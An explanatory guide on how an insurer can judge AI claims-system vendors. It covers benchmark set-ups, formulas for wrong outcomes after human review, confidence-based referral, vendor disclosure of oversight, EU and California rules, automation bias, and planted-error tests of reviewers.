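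An outside tester removes the vendor's conflict of interest, but the result still depends on how the test is set up. The foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, recorded two scores for GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to its task, and 99.9% with a different adapter. OpenAI highlighted the higher score in its announcement. A buyer needs to know which set-up is closer to the product it will use.

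The software around the model can also cause errors. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one agent system and found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the system in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A claims system could fail in the same way if a customer's description of an injury set off a filter, and a test of the model alone would not reveal the problem.

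The insurer needs the name and version of the model the vendor tested, the test date, the settings used and the tools the model had. It should also ask whether the vendor's staff corrected any outputs before scoring them. The vendor may have tested a slower, more expensive setting than the one in its quotation, or its upstream provider may have replaced the model since the test. If the change is large enough to make the earlier evidence unreliable (a material change), the 97% does not apply to the product now on sale.

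### How many mistakes remain after review

Now suppose both figures hold on the insurer's own claims. Adjusters will still correct some of the system's errors, and they will sometimes reject a recommendation that was right. If they review every output, the number of wrong outcomes is:

**W = N[(1 − a)(1 − d) + a·f]**

Here *N* is the number of decisions and *a* is the system's accuracy. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of the system's errors that reviewers detect and correct. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject. The first term of the sum is the number of errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the number of correct outputs that they reject.

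The catch rates and false override rates below are invented to show how the calculation works for 100,000 decisions. Real rates have to come from tests of the reviewers.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 94% |
| Catch rate | 20% | 70% |
| False override rate | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| System errors before review | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 600 | 4,200 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers spoil | 194 | 470 |
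| **Wrong outcomes after review** | **2,594** | **2,270** |

Vendor B's system makes twice as many errors as Vendor A's, but the insurer ends up with 324 fewer wrong outcomes using Vendor B. This is because human review reduces wrong outcomes by 3,730 with Vendor B's system and by only 406 with Vendor A's.

This result depends on a large difference between the catch rates. If the adjusters performed as well with Vendor A's system as with Vendor B's, Vendor A's system would do much better, with 1,385 wrong outcomes. More generally, when the catch rate and the false override rate are the same for both systems, the more accurate one leaves fewer wrong outcomes, unless reviewers override correct outputs at a higher rate than they miss errors.

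Vendor A also wins if any one of the following is true and the other numbers stay the same:

- its reviewers catch more than about 31% of errors, instead of 20%
- Vendor B's reviewers catch less than about 65%, instead of 70%
- Vendor B's reviewers wrongly reject more than about 0.84% of correct outputs, instead of 0.5%

If Vendor B's catch rate fell by six points, perhaps during a busy month after a storm, the ranking would reverse. The insurer should therefore ask why reviewers would do so much better with Vendor B's system than with Vendor A's. Vendor B's screen might, for example, show the policy clause and photograph behind each recommendation, while Vendor A's shows only a sum and a button. If Vendor B can offer neither an explanation like this nor test results, the insurer has little reason to assume that the gap in catch rates exists.

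The formula also simplifies the work by treating every output as either right or wrong. It assumes that a false override always produces a wrong outcome, although a second adjuster might correct some of these. It uses one catch rate for all errors, but a reviewer may spot a misplaced decimal point more easily than a misread exclusion clause. It also assumes that the catch rate doesn't depend on accuracy, which is doubtful because adjusters who rarely see errors may stop looking for them. If they do, the insurer would gain less than it expected from an improvement in the vendor's system.

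The formula also counts all wrong outcomes equally. If those left by Vendor B's system cost the insurer 15% more on average than those left by Vendor A's, Vendor A is cheaper even though it leaves more of them. The formula omits reviewers' time too. Suppose reviewers need three minutes per claim to achieve Vendor B's 70% and one minute to achieve Vendor A's 20%. The insurer would spend about 3,300 extra hours to avoid 324 wrong outcomes, or roughly ten hours each. That may be worthwhile for refused house-fire claims but not for cracked windscreens.

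### When reviewers see only some of the outputs

Most buyers cannot afford to have a person check every case, so they would prefer the system to complete the easy ones and pass the doubtful ones to a reviewer. This works only if the system's stated confidence tends to be lower when its answer is wrong, and an accuracy figure does not measure that.

Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, measured how much this matters. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system returned one of four verdicts and a confidence percentage. The researchers then set a confidence threshold for each system, accepted answers at or above it, and treated the rest as cases for a clinician.

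The researchers used half the cases to find the threshold that required the least review while reaching a target of 76% correct outcomes, plus a five-point safety margin. They then applied that threshold, unchanged, to the other half. A system qualified if a cautious statistical estimate of its results, including the clinicians' contribution, still reached 76%.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
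| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated correct outcomes with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest clinician accuracy at which the system qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were 0.3 points apart in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 required about a third more human review to meet the same target. On 100,000 cases, that would be 9,600 extra reviews. Even with the extra review, GPT-5.4 had a lower estimated share of correct outcomes than Sonnet 5.

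The reason becomes clear from the formula that the researchers used for the combined result:

**R = c·p + (1 − c)·h**

The researchers assumed that clinicians get 90% of reviewed cases right. On that assumption, their results imply that about 78% of the answers accepted without review from GPT-5.4 were right, compared with about 84% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so fewer errors passed the confidence threshold and escaped review. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.12) with how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so a buyer could not have inferred one from the other.

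The amount of review a system needs to meet a single target is a rough measure. Some systems use only a few confidence levels, which leaves few possible thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better. Yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave a much better result than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels and could meet the target only if a clinician reviewed every case. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

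GLM-5.2 also failed to qualify, although it had the joint highest accuracy, 75.7%, and sent only 10.9% of cases for review. Its estimated result, 76.2%, was just above the target, but its cautious estimate, 72.5%, was too low. So few cases went to review that clinicians could not have made up the difference even if they had judged every one correctly.

No clinician reviewed these cases. The 90% clinician accuracy is an assumption applied equally to every case sent for review, although those cases are probably harder than average. If clinicians got only 75% of them right, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not.

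## Written descriptions of who oversees the system and with what powers

An estimate of how much human review improves a system's results holds only if somebody carries out the review. Before the insurer tests how many errors reviewers catch, it can ask each vendor to write down who reviews the system's outputs, when they do it, and what they can do about a mistake. This question is easy to include in the request for proposals. The answer may reveal that reviewers have no time to look for errors or no power to correct them, but proving that they catch errors takes a test.

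### What vendors disclose when buyers ask

The best evidence on vendors' answers comes from the questionnaire that Kuehnert and colleagues studied, the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet. The coalition is a group of more than 600 US public bodies that share tools for governing AI. The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions, which vendors answer in free-text boxes, and more than 300 public bodies have used it. The researchers interviewed ten people from public agencies as well as the nine vendor staff.

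Two of the researchers scored the 39 completed sheets separately, then settled their disagreements. Their rubric, from the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, gives 1 for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial information and 3 for substantive information. Vendors did best at explaining their product's intended use and its limits, for which 16 of the 39 sheets earned a 3. On training data, 22 sheets earned a 1.

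More than half of the sheets (21) contained no performance results, so a buyer could not use them to compare vendors' accuracy. In 18 of those, the vendor mentioned a measure such as word error rate but gave no figure. Other vendors gave a figure without describing the test, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". No sheet earned a 3 for its performance metrics.

Vendors also gave little detail about governance, which includes oversight. When asked in the questionnaire to describe their approach to responsible AI, many left the box empty, gave a broken link or replied that the work was "in progress". One vendor wrote that it managed algorithmic bias (unfair treatment of some groups of people) through "a mandatory human review process".

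That phrase doesn't tell a buyer who the reviewers are or what they look at. It may also describe the wrong remedy, because an adjuster who sees one refusal at a time cannot tell whether the system refuses claims from one district twice as often as claims from another. Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as an example of something that people have to monitor using combined data from many decisions.

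All 39 vendors had dealings with an AI governance coalition, so other vendors may disclose even less. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement of how much detail is enough.

### Why the answers are thin

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about public records law, which lets anyone request documents from a US government agency. One vendor feared that competitors would get its answers this way. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Vendors that build on another company's model often did not know how that company had trained it.

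Some vendors also treated the questionnaire as advertising. The coalition keeps a public, searchable registry of completed sheets, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet. When asked about performance, one vendor reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, which may interest buyers but does not show whether the reports were correct.

The insurer can remove some of these obstacles. It is a private company, so public records law does not require it to release a vendor's answers, and it can sign a confidentiality agreement. Questions about oversight are also less sensitive than questions about methods, because a competitor would learn little about how a product works from the number of reviewers, their hours and the job title of the person who can stop the product. A vendor also does not need its upstream provider to tell it who reviews its own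 product.

Kuehnert and colleagues see the sheet as a way to start a conversation, not as an assessment, so they advise the coalition not to certify the quality of products based on the sheets alone. They suggest that governments also share their experiences of vendors with each other. A privacy specialist at one agency recalled that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it knew the questions were not a trap. A buyer who is told that a system has "mandatory human review" can likewise treat that answer as the start of a conversation and ask what happens during a review.

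Standard questionnaires make vendors easier to compare, because a buyer can see which of them left the same question blank. But a vendor usually writes one set of answers for all its customers, and those answers cannot describe the insurer's own adjusters, so the insurer has to write that part of the description itself.

### What reviewers need

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to define when oversight reduces risk. According to the paper, a reviewer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to be effective. A buyer can look for each of these conditions in a vendor's description.

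Causal power means that the reviewer can change what the system does or the consequences. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The vendor should therefore list which outputs people review and when, since an adjuster who sees a refusal after the letter has gone out is too late to prevent it. It should also explain whether a reviewer's rejection of an output takes effect immediately or needs a manager's consent. The insurer also needs to know who may stop the whole system, how long that takes, what happens to payments already under way, and who may restart it. If the insurer's supervisor can stop the system only by telephoning the vendor's support desk, they may be unable to stop it at night.

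A reviewer without real choices may also see the job differently. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. These findings are about how people felt, so they do not show that such reviewers miss more errors.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose the right response. Gaube and colleagues divide this into having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. At the insurer, an adjuster whose screen shows only a recommended sum lacks the information. If the photographs are four clicks away, a busy adjuster may not notice the one that matters. An adjuster who reads "80% confidence" without knowing what the figure measures may misinterpret it.

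Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had practised on a system's mistakes became better at spotting them later, so the insurer should ask whether the vendor's training includes wrong recommendations. It should also ask whether adjusters see the recommendation before forming their own view, because seeing an answer early tends to pull people's judgement towards it. The vendor could hide the recommendation until the adjuster has decided, but this would lose much of the time the system saves.

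Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. People lose it when they are tired or bored. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles where almost nothing happens. The description should therefore include shift lengths, breaks and workload.

Fitting intentions means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. An adjuster whose bonus depends on the number of claims closed each day has a reason to approve whatever the system recommends. Gaube and colleagues raise the same concern about productivity targets. Having to explain a decision may make reviewers more careful, but if they must write a report only when they reject a recommendation, some will accept recommendations they doubt. The insurer can ask how much work it takes to accept or reject a recommendation.

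Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If so, an adjuster who had neither the time nor the information to notice a wrongful refusal does not deserve the blame for it. A description that makes reviewers responsible for every error but gives them few powers should worry the insurer, because it mainly protects the vendor.

The four conditions come from a conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, since that depends on the setting. A buyer can use the conditions to rule out an arrangement that plainly lacks one of them, but not to establish that an arrangement is good enough.

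Gaube and colleagues turned similar ideas into a template that a vendor and a buyer could fill in together. It covers the task, the AI system, its users, its overseers, and how the overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down the roles showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The researchers also found that detailed answers required people who do the work as well as technical and governance specialists. The insurer should therefore ask who wrote the vendor's description, and have a senior adjuster help with the insurer's part of the template.

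### How long reviewers have for each case

A buyer can estimate the time available for each case from three numbers:

**t = 3,600 × R × h / C**

Here *R* is the number of reviewers, *h* is the hours each spends reviewing per day, *C* is the number of cases per day, and *t* is the time per case in seconds. Suppose a vendor's ten reviewers check all 8,000 recommendations that its customers receive each day. If each spends six hours reviewing, the team has 216,000 seconds in total, which leaves 27 seconds per case to read the whole claim file and make a decision.

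Most cases would probably get even less than 27 seconds. If 5% of cases (400) need five minutes each, less than 13 seconds remain for each of the others. If two reviewers are ill, the average for all cases falls to about 22 seconds. To spend three minutes on every case, the vendor would need 67 reviewers. Its ten reviewers could instead spend three minutes per case on 1,200 cases, or 15% of the total. That might be sensible, but the vendor would have to explain how it chooses the 15% and stop claiming that people check everything.

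Half a minute may be enough to review a claim for a cracked windscreen. The insurer can check by timing its own adjusters on a few dozen old claims of each type.

In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline marks, or on the kinds of answer where they expected the system to be too generous. The workshops explored how people experienced oversight, so they don't show how many errors a targeted search would find.

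Averages also hide busy periods. The insurer's 100,000 claims a year come to about 400 per working day. Four adjusters who review for six hours a day, at three minutes per claim, can handle 480. If a storm brings 800 claims a day for ten working days, 3,200 claims will be waiting at the end. Once claims return to normal, the adjusters can clear only 80 of these a day, so the backlog will take another 40 working days to clear.

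Under that pressure, adjusters will probably review faster unless the insurer has decided in advance what to do instead. It could let customers wait, borrow staff from another department, or reserve full review for refusals and large payments. The vendor has to explain what its software does when the queue is full. Some buyers might accept a setting that releases small payments without review, but applying it to refusals would remove human approval when the adjusters were busiest.

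### What the law lets a buyer expect

The EU's AI Act will require some of this information for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and lending. The Act places most duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. In most purchases this is the vendor.

According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* page, a provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The information supplied with the system must also cover the human oversight measures, including any that help people interpret the output.

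Article 14 deals with design. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor how it is working
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
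- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A buyer can therefore ask for two lists, one of the oversight measures built into the product and one of those the buyer's own staff will have to carry out.

The buyer, as the deployer, also has a duty under Article 26(2). It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them (European Commission, *Article 26*). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a vendor could warn adjusters about automation bias in its manual while the insurer's daily targets push them to approve everything.

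None of these duties applies yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. Articles 13, 14 and 26(2) kept their wording but received new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Date from which the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and lending | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

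The general starting date had been 2 August 2026, but according to the official text on EUR-Lex, technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

The duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards, and the vendor can keep selling new copies of the unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private buyer in 2028 should ask when the vendor first sold this type of system and what has changed since, because the vendor may have no duty under Article 14.

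Article 25(4) of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Once the rule applies, a vendor of a high-risk system will find it harder to claim that its model supplier gives it no information.

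The insurer's claims system probably falls outside the high-risk category. In its summary of deployers' duties, the law firm Taylor Wessing lists the insurance uses in that category as risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, but the insurer wants help with home and motor claims. The insurer can still copy Article 14's list into its request for proposals, and a vendor that also sells high-risk systems will need to prepare the answers anyway.

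California defines human involvement more directly. In 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under these rules, a person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If nobody meets this test, the business may have to notify the people affected and let them opt out. Businesses have to comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare, so they too do not cover the insurer's claims.

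Any buyer can still use California's definition as a convenient test. It covers what the person overseeing the system knew and did, whereas Article 14 covers what a system enables people to do. An adjuster with full authority to reject a refusal but only 27 seconds to review it would struggle to meet California's requirement to analyse the output and the other evidence.

### A weak answer and a strong one

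The insurer asks both finalists to describe human oversight of their claims systems. Vendor A replies, "Our platform keeps a human in the loop at all times. Experienced claims professionals oversee its recommendations and can step in whenever they need to." This may be true, but the insurer cannot even tell whether these professionals work for Vendor A or are the insurer's own adjusters.

Vendor B answers question by question:

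| Question | Vendor B's answer |
|---|---|
| Who reviews? | The insurer's adjusters. Six reviewers at Vendor B also check a sample of recommendations from all its customers. |
| Which outputs, and when? | Adjusters approve every refusal, and every payment above €500, before it takes effect. Smaller payments go out automatically. Vendor B's team checks 300 of about 8,000 recommendations the next day, chosen at random. |
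| With what information? | The full claim file, with the policy clause and photographs behind the recommendation marked. |
| With what training? | Two days, including 40 old claims that the system got wrong. |
| With what authority? | An adjuster can reject any recommendation without a manager's consent. Approving and rejecting both take one click and a reason chosen from a list. |
| How does the system stop? | Either of two supervisors at the insurer can halt automatic payments from the dashboard. Unsent payments wait, but payments already with the bank go through. |
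| What happens under overload? | When an adjuster has 120 claims waiting, the supervisor receives an alert and further claims wait. The system never sends a refusal without approval. |
| What does Vendor B not know? | How many errors the insurer's adjusters will catch, and what data the upstream provider used to train the model. |

The insurer can check parts of this answer before buying. Vendor B's six reviewers, working six hours a day, would have about seven minutes for each of their 300 cases, which is plausible. The insurer can also ask to press the stop button during the demonstration and to see the 40 claims used in training.

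The detail also makes weaknesses easier to find. If both supervisors work only office hours, nobody can stop the automatic payments at night. If about 5% of recommendations are refusals, Vendor B's random sample will contain only about 15 refusals a day across all its customers. The insurer might ask for a sample with more refusals, since mistaken refusals hurt policyholders most.

Vendor B may just be better at writing proposals. It could have described a process that nobody follows, and Vendor A's reviewers might do careful work that its sales team has never had to explain. The insurer should send Vendor A the same eight questions before marking it down. If Vendor A still cannot say who can stop the payments, the insurer can reasonably assume that nobody has decided who can.

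## Tests of whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Vendor B admits that it does not know how many errors the insurer's adjusters will catch, and the insurer can't work this out from a list of job titles, hours and powers. It can find out only by giving adjusters some recommendations that it knows are wrong and counting how many they correct. Researchers have run similar experiments on doctors and other professionals, but the results vary too much for the insurer to safely use a figure from any of them.

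### Why people accept wrong recommendations

One experiment closely resembles the test the insurer needs. Researchers gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit the replies before sending them. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four. Five of the 20 noticed the error in a draft that gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

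These physicians had expertise, authority and the text in front of them, which is most of what a vendor can promise in a written description of oversight. Automation bias is one likely reason they still missed so many errors.

Showing reviewers the evidence behind an answer can make this worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with help from a large language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model's advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, physicians were more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong. Their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%, and their acceptance of correct advice rose from 34% to 77%. Vendor B's screen marks the policy clause and photographs behind each recommendation. Adjusters might use these to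 check the recommendation faster, or they might take a marked clause as proof that someone has already checked it.

Experienced reviewers catch more of a system's errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

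The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from AI if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology staff, found that automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7% of cases. It was no more frequent under time pressure, but the experiment recorded so few cases that it could easily have missed an effect. Time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors more severe.

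A larger pathology trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), found much less harm. The AI system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted only 12 in which a pathologist did worse by adopting the error. People can therefore work safely with a fallible system in some settings, and the insurer needs to know whether its claims department is one of them.

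### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran a simulated baggage-screening task in which volunteers looked for tools among other everyday objects. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and later studies have found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

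Detection depends on how often each type of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the insurer's system often misplaces a decimal point but misreads a flood exclusion only twice a year, adjusters may become good at catching misplaced decimal points and still miss almost every misread exclusion.

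*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that people who rarely see a target can generally still recognise it, but they demand more evidence before reporting one and may stop looking sooner. Some recent studies, including one of road hazards and one of blood cells, found that this happened only when people learned after each case whether they had been right. Adjusters rarely learn about the errors they miss, so the effect may be weaker for them. Nearly all this research also concerns images, whereas adjusters mostly read text.

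Even so, buyers should distrust a catch rate from a test in which errors were common. In the experiment on patient messages, 22% of the drafts were faulty. An adjuster using a system that is right 97% of the time will see a wrong recommendation in about one of every 33 claims, and may be less alert than a physician who sees an error in one of every four or five drafts. The catch rate in the wrong-outcomes formula may therefore fall as the vendor's accuracy improves.

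### Override rates and review times

A vendor that has never tested its reviewers may offer their override rate instead, since it can take this from its logs in minutes. The override rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that reviewers reject or change, rightly or wrongly:

**O = (1 − a)d + a·f**

As before, *a* is the system's accuracy, *d* is the catch rate and *f* is the false override rate. Very different teams can produce the same *O*. The table shows two such teams, each reviewing 100,000 recommendations.

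| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System errors | 3,000 (3%) | 1,500 (1.5%) |
| Catch rate | 50% | 100% |
| False override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Errors corrected | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 485 | 493 |
| **Override rate** | **1.99%** | **1.99%** |
| Errors missed | 1,500 | 0 |

Team 1 misses 1,500 errors and Team 2 misses none, but a sales presentation would show a rejection rate of about 2% for both. A reviewer who rejected every fiftieth claim without reading any would also have a 2% rejection rate.

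The override rate can still reveal very weak review. If the insurer's own test shows that the system is wrong 3% of the time, and adjusters override only 0.2% of its recommendations, they can be catching at most about 7% of the errors. A sudden drop in overrides is also worth investigating, although the system may simply have improved.

Review time has the same weakness. For example, the US health insurer Cigna used a program to compare patients' diagnoses with the tests and treatments it would pay for. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed off the mismatches in batches, refusing more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022 and spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the program was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster.

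Policyholders sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed, without deciding whether the reviews were lawful.

An average review time of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that most cases got no individual review, because nobody can read a medical file that quickly. A long average is much weaker evidence that cases were reviewed, because an adjuster who opens a claim, answers the phone and then clicks "approve" will appear in the log as having reviewed it for six minutes. The insurer should ask for the spread of times by type of claim and look first at the fastest tenth of the refusals.

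### How to plant errors and count the catches

A seeded error test measures the catch rate directly by mixing known errors into reviewers' normal work. Airports have done this for years. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. It adds a false image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real traveller's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

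**Choosing the errors.** The insurer's best source is old claims that the system got wrong during the pilot. It cannot use the 40 claims from Vendor B's training course, because the adjusters have already seen them. Before the test, two senior adjusters should decide the right answer to each claim and discard any they disagree on. The set should include serious errors that are hard to spot, because a test made up of easy ones, such as misplaced decimal points, will overstate how well the adjusters catch errors.

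The test should also include omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, points out that a reader can check a false citation against the record, but nothing in a document shows that an authority is missing. The reader can find the omission only by redoing the work. If the system's summary of a claim omits a second leak, an adjuster who reads only the summary cannot notice.

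A vendor may offer a second AI model as an extra reviewer, and that model needs the same test. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) measured how well AI models told faulty medical notes from correct versions of the same notes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. One model scored 0.89 when the error was in the text, but about 0.52 when the note left something out. Its standard instructions included "omissions are NOT errors". The models did better when they listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note. With the best method, a model caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones.

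The planted claims have to look like all the others, with recent dates, ordinary claim numbers and the usual screen. In fairness, adjusters should know that the insurer runs such tests, but they must not know which claims are planted or when they will arrive. The insurer needs the vendor's help because only the vendor can make the system display a chosen wrong recommendation.

Planted errors have to stay rare. The insurer handles about 400 claims a day, so four planted errors a day would add 1% to the workload and produce 200 test cases in ten weeks. A vendor that plants all 200 in one afternoon will get a higher catch rate, because its reviewers will soon suspect a test.

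Even a few planted errors can change how people work. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. One in ten of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained one, and told students afterwards where it was, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the extra displays, so the insurer should vary the errors it plants. It should also keep planting a few errors permanently, because reviewers may catch fewer errors once the test ends.

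Planting errors can be useful for measuring detection, but it may not be the best way to improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

A planted error that an adjuster approves must never lead to a payment or a letter. The safest method is to use copies of closed claims with invented customer details, and to have the software stop each copy as soon as the adjuster has decided. Somebody outside the claims team keeps a list of the planted claims and checks every evening that none has gone further. The insurer also has to keep the planted claims out of its accounts, its fraud statistics and any data the vendor uses to retrain the system.

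An adjuster should be counted as catching an error only if they correct it. In the experiment on patient messages, a physician could edit a draft, perhaps to make it friendlier, and still send it with the error. The insurer should write its scoring rule before the test starts, including how to score an adjuster who overturns a wrong refusal for an irrelevant reason or passes the claim to a colleague.

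It also needs the false override rate, which cannot be measured with planted errors. Senior adjusters can take a random sample of ordinary claims from the same weeks, decide independently which recommendations were correct, and count how many of the correct ones the original adjusters rejected.

Such a test requires money and some expertise. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast it with a checklist, which is cheap but which an arrangement can pass without working. They suggest testing when a checklist leaves the answer unclear. They also warn that results may not transfer to another setting, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after an update or a change of staff. The insurer could sensibly repeat the test after a material change to the system or the arrival of several new adjusters.

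Vendor B can run the test on its own six reviewers before the sale. The insurer should ask how many errors were planted, what types they were, who chose them, what share of the workload they made up and what the reviewers knew about the test. It should also ask for the scoring rule and the raw counts. A vendor that reports only that "our reviewers catch 95% of errors" has given the insurer another accuracy figure without the details needed to interpret it.

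### What the result means

Suppose the adjusters catch 130 of the 200 planted errors, or 65%. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 72%. If the insurer had planted only 20 errors and the adjusters had caught 13, the range would be about 43% to 82%, too wide to be of much use. The 65% figure describes the team as a whole. Each of the four adjusters saw only about 50 planted errors, so the insurer should not rank them or set their pay by the results.

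Suppose the adjusters also rejected 20 of 400 correct recommendations, a false override rate of 5%. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to read the two rates together. The theory distinguishes a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell an error from a correct output) from their response bias (how readily they report an error when they suspect one).

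The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* ("d-prime"):

**d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)**

The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Here *z*(0.65) is 0.39 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64, so *d′* is about 2.0, compared with zero for a reviewer who guessed.

Another team might catch 80% of the errors and wrongly reject 12% of the correct recommendations. Its *d′* is also about 2.0, so it is no better than the insurer's team at telling errors from correct recommendations. It catches more errors because it rejects recommendations more readily. On 100,000 recommendations with 3,000 errors, it would catch 450 more errors than the insurer's team, but it would also reject about 6,800 more correct recommendations. A vendor that advertises only the 80% leaves out these wrong rejections.

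The distinction also helps the insurer decide what to change. If *d′* is low, adjusters probably need better information, more time or more practice with the system's mistakes. If *d′* is high but the catch rate is low, they may be noticing problems and letting them pass, perhaps because a rejection takes four extra clicks or their bonus depends on speed.

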